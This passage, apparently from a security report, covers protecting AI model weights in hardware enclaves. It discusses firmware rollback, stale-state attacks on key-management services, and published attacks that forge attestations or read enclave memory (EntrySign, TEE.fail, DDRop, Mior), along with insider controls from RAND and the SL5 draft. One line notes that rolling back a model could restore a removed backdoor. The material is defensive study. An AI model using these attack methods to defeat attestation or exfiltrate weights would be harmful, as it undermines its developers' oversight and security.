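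In AMD's earlier design, each chip had one fixed signing key, and the firmware version appeared only as a field in the attestation. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to extract the key, and then forge an attestation for any version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same.

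The newer design depends on the root secret staying secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7003 processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They first loaded firmware through a flaw in an old version, so this was itself a rollback attack. AMD replies in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that firmware released since 2021 prevents that first step, but Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the host and can put the older firmware back. With the root secret, such an attacker can sign for any version, so raising the minimum version no longer protects against that machine. A cautious developer could refuse to release keys to this generation of chips.

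### How a vendor's fix reaches the policy

When a chip maker fixes a flaw, it releases new firmware with a higher version number. The host's administrators install it, and the people who run the KMS then raise the minimum version. If they raise it too early, servers without the new firmware can't get the key. If they never raise it, a host administrator can leave the old firmware in place, or reinstall it, and still get the key.

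The minimums differ between chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives these values for a flaw it fixed in late 2025:

| Processor series | Lowest safe firmware number | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29 | December 2, 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | December 15, 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | November 26, 2025 |

If an administrator set a single minimum for the whole company, a minimum of 5 would admit older processors that still had the flaw, and 29 would shut out repaired machines.

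A fix doesn't always change the version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* identifies another repair from the same period by a separate flag, and notes that the boot loader's version number did not change on the EPYC 7003. A KMS that checked only that number could not distinguish repaired boot loaders from unrepaired ones. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) expects vendors to publish the correct measurements with each patch, but someone at the AI company still has to read the bulletin and enter the right values.

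### Versions 4, 5 and 6 during an update

Suppose an AI company signs all its inference images with the same key. Version 4 had a flaw that exposed the enclave's memory, and version 5 fixed it. Every server now runs version 5. A researcher then finds a different flaw in version 5, so the company installs version 6 on a few servers at a time. The policy accepts versions 5 and 6 until every server has switched, following the Confidential Computing Consortium's procedure described earlier.

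The table shows which versions can obtain the key:

| Stage | Hash pinning | Signer pinning | Signer pinning with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5 | 4 and 5 | 5 (minimum 5) |
| During the update | 5 and 6 | 4, 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 (minimum 5) |
| Afterwards, if an administrator withdraws version 5 | 6 | 4, 5 and 6 | 6 (minimum 6) |
| Afterwards, if nobody does | 5 and 6 | 4, 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 (minimum 5) |
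| Version 6 fails and an administrator lowers the minimum to 4 | 6, until someone enters another hash | 4, 5 and 6 | 4, 5 and 6 (minimum 4) |

A host administrator with copies of the images could choose any version in the relevant cell. Under plain signer pinning, that includes every version the company has signed. After three years of monthly releases there would be 36, and a serious flaw in any one could expose the weights. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestations, similarly concludes that pinning a hash for its own components prevents a return to another version, but that a policy that checks the signer instead of a hash must also enforce expiry dates and revocation.

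A minimum version stops a host administrator from running an old image, but it doesn't stop the signer, who chooses the version number in the signed file. A dishonest signer could take version 4's code and sign it as version 7. Developers can also undermine the minimum by mistake if they fix a flaw and forget to raise the version number.

Amazon's enclave conditions have no version number to compare. An owner who uses signer pinning there could instead add an explicit denial for the hash of each retired image, which works as long as none is missed.

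The most likely failure is probably the one in the fourth row, where everything works but nobody remembers to remove version 5. A company could avoid this by giving version 5 an expiry date when it admits version 6. If the update then ran late, any servers still on version 5 would lose access to the key, and staff would have to ask for an extension.

### When an administrator lowers the minimum

Suppose the company finishes the update and raises the minimum to 6. That night, version 6 starts crashing. The administrator on duty wants to bring back version 5, which has a flaw that may be public by now, and has to lower the minimum to 5 to do it. If the administrator is in a hurry, or isn't sure which version the backup servers have, they might set it to 4. The service recovers either way, so no one gets a reminder to raise the minimum again.

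Hash pinning is safer here because the administrator can readmit version 5 without readmitting version 4. A minimum version number admits every signed version from that number up.

A dishonest host administrator could also cause the emergency by stopping the service, which they can do alone. A colleague who believes version 6 is faulty may then lower the minimum in good faith. The company should therefore require more approvals to lower a minimum than to raise it. It could instead configure the KMS so that the minimum can never be lowered, but then a broken version 6 would keep the service down until the company built and approved a version 7.

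Official advice on failed updates can leave a flawed old version in use. NVIDIA tells operators to "preserve rollback values" when they update an enclave image, so that they can go back if the update fails. The Confidential Computing Consortium likewise advises removing the new version from the policy after a failed update, leaving only the old one. This advice is sensible unless the company was replacing the old version because of a security flaw. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a way to make deliberate returns to an earlier state secure and auditable, which would at least record who went back and when.

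### An enclave that can't remember

The KMS has to store the current minimum. If it runs inside an enclave without its own permanent storage, it has to keep the minimum in an encrypted file on the host's disk. When the company raises the minimum from 4 to 6, the KMS writes a new file. A host administrator who kept a copy of the old file can restart the KMS and supply that copy. The file decrypts correctly and is unaltered, so the KMS can't detect that it is out of date. It sets its minimum to 4 and gives the key to version 4.

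Encryption and signatures don't show whether genuine data is the latest version. *MammothDP* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that answers questions about private data. The enclave keeps a "privacy budget", which limits how much its answers may reveal in total. If the host returns an old copy of the budget after each answer, the answers can together reveal more than the limit allows. An inference enclave that limited its total output to stop someone from smuggling out the weights could fail in the same way.

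A trusted counter solves this if the host can't turn it back. The KMS writes the counter's value into each file it saves. At startup it reads the counter and rejects any file with a lower value.

Crashes make this harder than it sounds. *Chimera* (2026), a design for groups of servers that have to agree on shared records, describes a dilemma about the order of the two steps:

- If the enclave advances the counter first and crashes before it saves the file, the latest file has a lower value than the counter. After the restart, this looks exactly like an attack, and the enclave can't safely continue.
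- If the enclave saves the file first, an attacker can interrupt it before the counter advances. The attacker may collect several different files with the same value and later choose among them.

### Trusted counters in 2026

Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, built a storage system for confidential virtual machines, which have no trusted counter in their hardware. SGX offered counters, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds, and heavy use wore them out within days. CVM-Store uses a counter service outside the machine instead. It saves changes in batches:

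1. The virtual machine reserves the next counter value and writes it into an encrypted record of the new state. It keeps the previous record.
2. It sends the value to the counter service, which accepts only a value higher than the last one.
3. After the service confirms, the machine switches to the new record.

If the machine crashes partway through, one of the two records should still match the counter, which avoids most of the dilemma in *Chimera*. Changes from the last unfinished batch may be lost, but they can't come back later as old data.

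With all protections on, CVM-Store wrote large files within about 1 percent of the disk's full speed and read them 1 to 19 percent slower. Updating the counter took between 1 and 281 milliseconds, depending on the service and settings. That delay matters to a busy database, but a KMS whose policy changes once a week could wait for the counter to update after every change.

The same system can protect the weights file. Sommer and colleagues point out that a host could swap in an older version of a model, which might bring back a backdoor that the developer had removed.

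The operator of the counter service must also be trusted. Sommer and colleagues assume that the service is honest, and they let its operator deliberately restore an old state by setting the counter to the matching value. An insider who ran both the host and the counter service could bring back the old minimum, so the company should give the two jobs to different people. It could also use a public log of policy changes, like the one proposed earlier, as the counter. The witnesses would have to sign a new random number from the KMS together with the latest root, because otherwise the host could show the KMS an old root along with an old file.

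Counters in ordinary hardware are weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. *Hello Again* (2026) defeated counters stored in a separate memory chip on both AMD and Intel computers by interfering with the connection to that chip.

A counter doesn't stop an attacker from running two copies of the current version at once and giving them different inputs. The design mentioned earlier for small devices handles this by limiting how many copies may run.

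When the KMS itself is updated, the old version has to pass its keys to the new one. *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing* (Castes and Bugnion, 2022) describes a design in which an enclave can move its data only to versions on an approved list, and its attestation includes its full version history. An auditor could then see whether the keys had ever passed through a flawed version. The design also separates the developers, who can't access the data, from the operators who start an update.

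### Urgent repairs and slow approval

Once a company learns of a flaw, it wants to replace the image within hours, but the controls that limit insiders, such as careful reading, several custodians and waiting periods, take time. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that a company's own rules may require it to fix serious flaws on every system within a short deadline. A dishonest developer who writes the urgent fix has an unusually good chance of hiding a leak in it, because the reviewers are in a hurry and everyone wants the change approved.

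The company can reduce this conflict by requiring the full review only for the part of an update that admits a new version, since that part can leak the weights. One person on duty can safely have the power to withdraw an old version, which may interrupt the service but can't leak the weights. Enclaves that are already running have the key in memory, so that person must also be able to shut them down.

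How long the company can leave the flawed version running depends on who can exploit it. If an attacker needs control of the host, the company might keep the service up for a few days and watch the host's administrators closely. If anyone on the internet can exploit the flaw by sending a query to the model, it should shut the service down at once.

Reviewers can also finish sooner if they have less to read. A 200-line fix to an approved image takes half an hour at the generous rate of 400 lines an hour used earlier. Moving to a new version of Linux to get the same fix could add hundreds of thousands of changed lines to review. The company should therefore add just the fix to the version it has already reviewed, and take the rest of the new release later.

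Building the approved hash into other software slows urgent changes. According to Trail of Bits, the messaging service Signal puts its enclave's hash in its app, so every change to the enclave requires a new release of the app. An AI company would have a similar problem if it built the list of approved hashes into its KMS code, although it would have far fewer copies to update.

Fixes from chip makers are easier in one respect, because the company can install new firmware and raise the minimum version without changing its own image. But if the company relies on attestable builds, the fix may also invalidate the evidence for that image. Imamura explains that when a chip maker revokes a firmware version, attestations made under that version no longer pass, and the company has to rebuild the image on repaired machines. If the build is reproducible, the company needs only a new attestation. Otherwise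 the hash may change, and the custodians would have to approve a new image during an emergency even though the source code hasn't changed.

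## AMD's microcode signing flaw, TEE.fail and the trust placed in chip makers

Every control described so far relies on the chip to report correctly which code it is running. Someone who can forge an attestation can put the approved hash in it, run a different program and still receive the data key.

### From the attestation up to the chip maker

Shen and Qin describe how trust is built up on an AMD server:

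1. A small security processor inside the main chip starts first. It runs code that AMD fixed in the silicon, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. This code checks and loads AMD's security firmware.
3. The firmware measures each confidential virtual machine, manages the keys that encrypt its memory, and writes its attestation.
4. The firmware signs the attestation with the key derived from the chip's root secret, which AMD stores in permanent fuses. AMD's certificate for that key leads back to AMD's own root key.

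AMD therefore has one kind of key that certifies chips and another that approves firmware. The design implies that several of a chip maker's employees could defeat a customer's controls:

| Position at the chip maker | What this person, or a thief with the same access, could do |
|---|---|
| Holder of the certification key | Certify a key that was never in any chip, then sign attestations for any program on any computer |
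| Holder of the firmware signing key | Sign firmware that reports false measurements or copies out an enclave's memory |
| Worker who handles chips' secrets during production | Copy the secrets and impersonate those chips |
| Author of firmware or microcode | Hide a flaw in an update that every customer installs |
| Chip designer | Add a hidden instruction or circuit that an update may not be able to remove |

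The certification key would be the most convenient for stealing weights. The thief would also need the encrypted weights, a connection to the KMS and any login it requires, but wouldn't have to enter the data center. Malicious firmware is less convenient because somebody has to install it on the right servers.

An AI developer can check its own engineers' backgrounds and monitor their work. It has no right to do either with staff at AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, or at the factories that make their chips, and it usually doesn't know who those staff are.

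It can't properly check their work either. Microcode is a layer inside the processor that breaks complex instructions into simpler steps. In *CustomProcessingUnit*, Borrello, Easdon and colleagues point out that manufacturers keep its details confidential, which prevents independent audits. Testing a finished chip from outside is also difficult. An instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, and in *Breaking The x86 ISA*, Domas put the number of possible instructions at about 1.3 × 10^36. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 billion billion years, so anyone looking for a hidden instruction has to guess where to search.

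### The AMD microcode flaw

AMD can change its processors' microcode with patches, and the processor should accept only patches that AMD has signed. Anyone able to load their own patch can change how instructions work for every program on the machine, including programs inside an enclave. In February 2025 five Google researchers disclosed a flaw, which they named EntrySign, that let them load their own patches.

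A digital signature normally covers a hash of a file, so it is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, a function that two parties who share a secret key use to check that nobody has altered a message between them. Anyone who has the key can work out how to change a message and keep the same result. Every AMD processor needed the CMAC key to check patches, so a researcher who extracted it from one processor could attack all the others that used it.

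According to Google's account, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the researchers obtained the key from an old Zen 1 processor and found that it was an example printed in a US government standard for CMAC. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. With the key, the researchers created their own public key that the processor accepted as AMD's, and patches that passed the signature check, without needing AMD's private signing key.

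According to AMD, someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and defeat the secrecy and integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* (heise online) reports that Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. If an enclave relied only on that instruction to create its temporary keys, the host could predict the private key and decrypt the KMS's reply.

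Google told AMD about the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on December 17. In January the computer maker ASUS accidentally revealed the flaw in its public notes for a motherboard update. Google and AMD announced it on February 3, and Google held back the full details until March 5 to give customers time to install the fix. AMD did not add its newest processors, Zen 5, to the list of affected products until April.

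The repair replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. A firmware update also puts the new check in place before anyone can load a patch. The attestation shows whether a machine has the repair, so a KMS can refuse machines without it.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warned in April that repairing AMD's flaw requires new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer as well as an operating-system update. Updated versions of Linux keep unrepaired machines on the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. A developer that rents its servers has to wait for AMD to write a fix, the manufacturer to package it and the cloud company to install it.

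AMD has been less willing to act on the theft of the EPYC 7003's root secret, described earlier. Shen and Qin found that they could recover the secret because AMD had protected the fuses that store it against reading but not properly against writing. AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack starts with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

### Attacks on the memory connection

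A server's main memory is on separate chips, so an enclave's encrypted data has to leave the processor. In autumn 2025 two university teams showed how to defeat the encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, according to KU Leuven's announcement. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and extended it to newer memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a fourth attack in September 2026.

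| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected technology | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
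| DDRop | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | A forged Intel attestation, and a protected Intel virtual machine's memory |

All four attacks require somebody to open a server and fit the device. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's operating system, which a host administrator already has. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key with WireTap takes 45 minutes, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes.

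WireTap and TEE.fail work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the memory traffic but can recognize repetitions. When Intel's software signs something, it looks up entries in a table, and a secret number determines which entries it chooses. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which ones the software fetched, and worked out the signing key from a single signature. Intel's earlier design for ordinary computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and server versions had to handle up to a terabyte.

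Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, so an attacker's main obstacle is now getting access to a suitable machine.

An attacker could buy an Intel server, extract its attestation key at home, and sign a false attestation that contains the approved hash of an AI company's inference image. If the company's policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attestation will pass, however well the company guards its own data center.

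### NVIDIA's dependence on the processor

TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and NVIDIA differently. It broke Intel's attestation completely. On AMD's newest servers, it extracted keys from a program inside a virtual machine but did not forge an AMD attestation. Without extracting any NVIDIA key, it presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as its own and ran a language-model application with no enclave protection while the checks still passed.

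The trick worked because the forged Intel attestation made the software that reported on the GPU look trustworthy. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a related weakness. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on an enclave on the main processor, so the GPU can't enforce them by itself. A developer that buys NVIDIA's chips to protect its weights therefore also has to trust Intel or AMD.

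The draft calls for AI chips that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever software the host runs, and for tamper protection on the chip's cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted during calculation. A company buying servers in 2026 can't get these features on request. Thiergart and colleagues warn that they take years to develop, so AI companies have to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

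### How the makers replied

In its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD declined to provide any mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. It had given the KU Leuven team a similar answer in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and it told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

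The makers have a point, because they designed these products for guarded data centers and had said so before the attacks. Some of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke were blockchain networks in which strangers contribute their own machines, so the attacker already owned the hardware. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

But the chip makers also advertise enclaves as protection from the cloud company, whose technicians can open the servers. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so a lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has used it.

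### New attacks in 2026

DDRop shows that attackers can interfere with memory traffic as well as read it. The processor can check that its memory contents are properly encrypted but not that they are up to date, much like the KMS that accepts an old file from the host's disk. The DDRop device secretly discards some of the data the processor sends to memory, so the processor later reads the old contents. It runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier devices for DDR5 had to slow the server down, which made them easier to notice. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and can do everything else through software.

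De Meulemeester and colleagues used it in two ways against Intel's TDX. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host read its memory, and then restored everything so that its attestation didn't change. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's stronger memory-protection mode stops the first attack but not the second. The forged measurement is more dangerous for a developer that relies on attestation, because a KMS would give the data key to the machine that presented it.

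An attack that year broke AMD's attestation without any physical device. AMD processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each part of memory, and the security processor prepares it at start-up. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The preparation appears to succeed, but important protections are never set up. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. Researchers had previously attacked the system that routes these reads and writes, and AMD's fixes evidently didn't stop every attack of this kind.

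The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior and a second software attack. In *SKYFALL*, a privileged program on the host recovers data left in the processor's cache, including data from confidential virtual machines. It can also recover decrypted microcode patches, which might help outsiders study code that AMD keeps secret.

### Flaws, stolen keys and planted backdoors

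All of these flaws were accidents or accepted compromises. Outside researchers found them, and chip makers can fix some. The researchers also extracted keys from individual chips, which let them impersonate those chips but not certify new ones.

A chip maker's own signing keys would be far more valuable, and thieves have already obtained other signing keys from hardware companies. In 2022 hackers stole code-signing certificates from NVIDIA, and criminals used them to sign Windows malware. In 2023 extortionists who had broken into the motherboard company MSI published private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's start-up firmware. Neither theft exposed a root key for attestation.

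There seems to be no public case of anyone planting a backdoor in a chip's attestation, but researchers have built microcode backdoors in the laboratory. In 2017, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues reverse-engineered the microcode of older AMD processors, and their test programs included Trojans that an attacker could trigger from a web page (*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*).

The lack of known insider backdoors is not very reassuring, because a good one would look like a mistake. Nothing suggests that anyone at AMD chose the published CMAC key to create a backdoor. But that choice would have suited an employee who wanted one, because it looked like an innocent mistake and went unreported for years.

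For most AI companies, a dishonest chip designer is probably a smaller danger than one of their own employees acting dishonestly. A backdoor in every server processor would be worth much more than one set of weights, and an attacker would risk exposing it with each use. But Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers who may spend up to $1 billion and several years on an operation, and such attackers could afford to recruit someone at a chip maker.

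### Revoking keys and requiring two makers

When a maker learns that a thief has one chip's key, it can revoke that chip's certificate, and a KMS that checks for revocations will then refuse requests that use the stolen key. Until then, the key works normally. Chuang and colleagues took Intel's key from a machine that had fully trusted status. Revoking a root key is much harder because every genuine chip certified under it would also fail the check, and the service would stop until the maker issued new certificates.

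A KMS could instead require attestations from two makers, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centers. If each maker independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that a forger could defeat both would be 0.04 percent. But the two attestations must come from the same machine, or the forger can use a genuine one from another machine, as happened with NVIDIA's. And if one attestation relies on the other, they aren't independent.

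Two signatures also can't prevent a leak from memory. The weights pass through both the main processor and the GPU, and a flaw in either could expose them. With the same figures, the chance that at least one maker is compromised is nearly 4 percent. A two-supplier rule works better for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Thiergart and colleagues apply it there by placing two devices in series, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

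### Open designs, customer signatures and chip testing

Open designs would let outsiders read the part of the chip on which the rest of its security depends. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, a small security block for larger chips, and published its circuits and firmware. OpenTitan, which the nonprofit company lowRISC runs with Google and others, is an open design that can serve as a separate security chip. Someone reading an open version of AMD's signature check might well have noticed that it used an example key from a public standard. After AMD published some of its security firmware in 2023, a researcher did find typing errors and missing checks in the code, according to Shen and Qin.

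But customers can't easily confirm that the chip they receive matches the published design. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with enclaves. Caliptra also covers only a small part of a processor, and it would not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, which attack the connection to main memory.

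A chip could also require the customer's signature on firmware as well as the maker's, which Caliptra's design allows. A thief with only the maker's signing key then couldn't install special firmware on one company's servers. The customer would still be approving code that it mostly can't read, and each urgent fix would need another signature. On rented servers, the cloud company might hold the second key. AMD already has a feature that locks a processor to start-up firmware signed by the server's manufacturer, but Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers never turn it on.

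Testing a random sample of chips can reveal tampering if enough chips are affected. If 1 percent of a large delivery has been altered, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If an attacker has altered only 5 chips out of 10,000, the chance is about 14 percent. The test must also recognize the alteration, and a thorough examination destroys the chip. Comparing sampled chips only with one another can't reveal a backdoor in the design, because every chip has it.

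### Guarding particular machines

Physical safeguards are the best defense against interposers, and an AI company can arrange them without waiting for a chip maker. It could inspect the memory sockets before a server goes into use, seal the case, and have two people present whenever anyone opens it. A server sent away for repair should lose access to keys until someone has inspected it again.

The KMS must also check that a request comes from one of the guarded machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check a server's location or keep a list of approved processors. A company protecting model weights could record each processor's public key when it installs the server, and have the KMS accept only attestations signed by those keys. The KMS would then reject attestations signed with a key from someone else's server, or with a new key that a thief had certified using the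 maker's root key. On AMD servers, the company would have to update the list with each firmware version, because the signing key changes too.

Such a list also helps when a client receives a genuine attestation from one server but is connected to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a legitimate server but sent its data to a compromised one. The protocol confirmed which software was running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was also affected.

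Checking processors against an approved list can't detect an interposer in a listed server. The company also has to update the list whenever a machine fails or the company expands. Anyone who can add a processor without a second approval could add one they had already tampered with at home. The company should therefore require the same approvals for changes to the list as for changes to the key release policy.

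## The 2026 SL5 draft standard: vetting, custodians and dual authorization

Nearly every control described so far ends with an employee approving something, such as a code change, a new image hash or an addition to the list of processors. A company needs a way to choose those employees, notice if one turns against it, and stop anyone from acting alone. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sets out what this takes at five levels of security. A draft standard from March 2026 specifies the top level in more detail.

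### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a company could probably stop, and each level includes everything required below it. This table picks out rules that affect the people who write, build or approve code:

| Level | Attackers | Rules added for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff can reach the weights, and the company logs their access |
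| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | Staff need a hardware security key for sensitive work, and nobody can edit the logs |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Two people approve each change to sensitive code; extensive screening every six months |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups | At least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code that handles the weights |
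| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone, and nobody can recover a lost key |

The security levels first address dishonest employees at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, so such a company may stop most phishing and still be badly exposed to its own staff.

The SL3 approval rule covers more people than those who can open the weights file. RAND treats any code that can access the weights as sensitive, along with any code or configuration that affects the system's security. That includes the work of enclave developers and policy administrators. RAND also warns about ways to bypass the second approval, such as a command that forces a change through.

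The 24-hour wait at SL4 is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers. Without it, the attacker could propose a malicious change from one employee's account and approve it from another's while both employees were asleep. The wait stops two dishonest colleagues only if a third person looks at the change during that time.

At SL4, RAND also asks for the enclaves described earlier, which keep their own keys and run only prespecified, audited and signed code. This code may output only the model's responses. The hardware should resist physical attack, which the GPUs of 2024 did not.

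The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND's limits at SL3 are a compromise:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights if a limit on output prevents copying
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 may make copies

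If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of turning dishonest in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent in a group of 100, 39 percent in a group of 50 and 18 percent in a group of 20. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but group size matters a great deal for any similar figure. An engineer who writes the enclave's code but never uses it wouldn't count toward any of these limits.

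### The SL5 draft and the attacker it assumes

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that started in March 2025. About 100 specialists contributed to its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. On its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it predicts that on the current path companies probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

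The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It also has "access developed over decades", which could include people it recruited long before it needed them.

The draft is an overlay that adds requirements to the US government's main catalog of security controls. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. That probably explains why it has no entry for separation of duties, the ordinary practice of dividing a sensitive job among several people. The draft expects most such controls to come from existing government baselines.

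### Only signed code near the weights

In the draft, a Weight Enclave is an isolated zone of the company's network that contains the weights and every system that works on them directly. It is much larger than the processor enclaves described so far. The draft leaves open whether it needs its own rack, room or building.

The draft forbids running any code in a Weight Enclave until somebody has tested and signed it, and forbids writing code interactively there. On an ordinary research cluster, an engineer can open a coding session, load a model and save any part of it. In a Weight Enclave, the engineer would have to submit a finished program and wait for a signature. This gives a colleague a chance to notice an attempt to copy the weights if the author and the signer are different people, which the draft doesn't explicitly require.

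The rule will be unpopular with researchers. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give full access to the weights. Replacing those tools with approved ones also makes the approvers' job harder, because a dangerous tool can look harmless. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight, which someone could call repeatedly to copy the whole model.

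The draft gives little detail on how to test the code. It refers to a general testing control, and the guidance for that control lists counterfeit detection, component origin, configuration settings and physical inspection. These are mostly hardware checks, and an inference program with a hidden leak could pass all of them.

A physical limit on outgoing data backs up the review. The draft doesn't give a number, but for SL4 RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the weights' total size per year. At that rate, copying the whole file would take 20 years. A compressed version or a part of the model could still be useful to a thief, so RAND advises assuming an effective size of a tenth of the full weights or less, which cuts the time to two years or less. The limit would slow the theft even if a developer, a reviewer and a signer worked together, which would defeat any approval rule.

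### Two people for each weight operation

Under the draft, each company decides which actions need dual authorization, with emphasis on those involving the protected models or the keys that guard them. For an operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone at the highest of five sensitivity levels. One reason Thiergart and colleagues give for the rule is that private vetting is weak, so a company can't be sure enough of any one employee to depend on that person alone.

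With the same 1 percent figure and 20 approvers, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 18 percent, and the chance that at least two are is 1.7 percent. Requiring two people would therefore cut the risk to about a tenth if dishonesty were random. It probably isn't, because a dishonest employee can look for an accomplice or wait for a shift with a colleague who approves everything. The government catalog suggests rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to rely on a standing arrangement.

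The rule is similar to the quorum approval of policy edits described earlier, but its minimum is lower. Two people are enough, and only one of them needs the deepest vetting.

The draft applies the same principle to buildings. All of the SL5 network's equipment and workstations must be in Red Zones, which are windowless, shielded areas modeled on the rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. At least two authorized people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter without an escort, and a custodian must stay with everyone else the whole time.

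### The five sensitivity levels

Every position at the company receives a level from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The draft describes the bottom and the top most fully:

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, more monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
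| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also to follow dual authorization and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (custodians) | Also intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special procedures and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", named after the long questionnaire that the US government uses for national security jobs. The government form asks about many subjects, including past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and crimes. The company would ask similar questions and check the answers against records that private employers may legally use.

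Rescreening takes place every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if monitoring raises concerns or the employee moves to a more sensitive job. The intervals for a receptionist and a weight custodian are surprisingly close. The 13-month interval is also looser than the rule at RAND's SL3, two levels below SL5, where anyone with access to the weights or sensitive systems is extensively screened every six months. If a SenL-5 employee runs into serious debt at a random moment, the next scheduled screening is on average six and a half months away under the draft, compared with three months under RAND's rule. Continuous monitoring is evidently meant to fill the gap.

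The US government has been moving away from fixed reinvestigation intervals. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, the federal rule for contractors sets no interval, and under it employees are to follow official guidance on reinvestigation and continuous vetting.

### Where the people who shape enclave code would fall

A position's level depends on its access to the protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. The exact definitions are in a separate document, the SenL Framework, so these placements are inferences from the draft:

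| Role | Likely level | What the draft leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave developer | SenL-3 to SenL-5 | Whether writing code that handles the weights counts as access to them |
| Build engineer | SenL-4 or SenL-5 | Whether signing a program needs two people |
| Policy administrator | SenL-5 | Whether a policy edit is a "weight operation", which would require a custodian |

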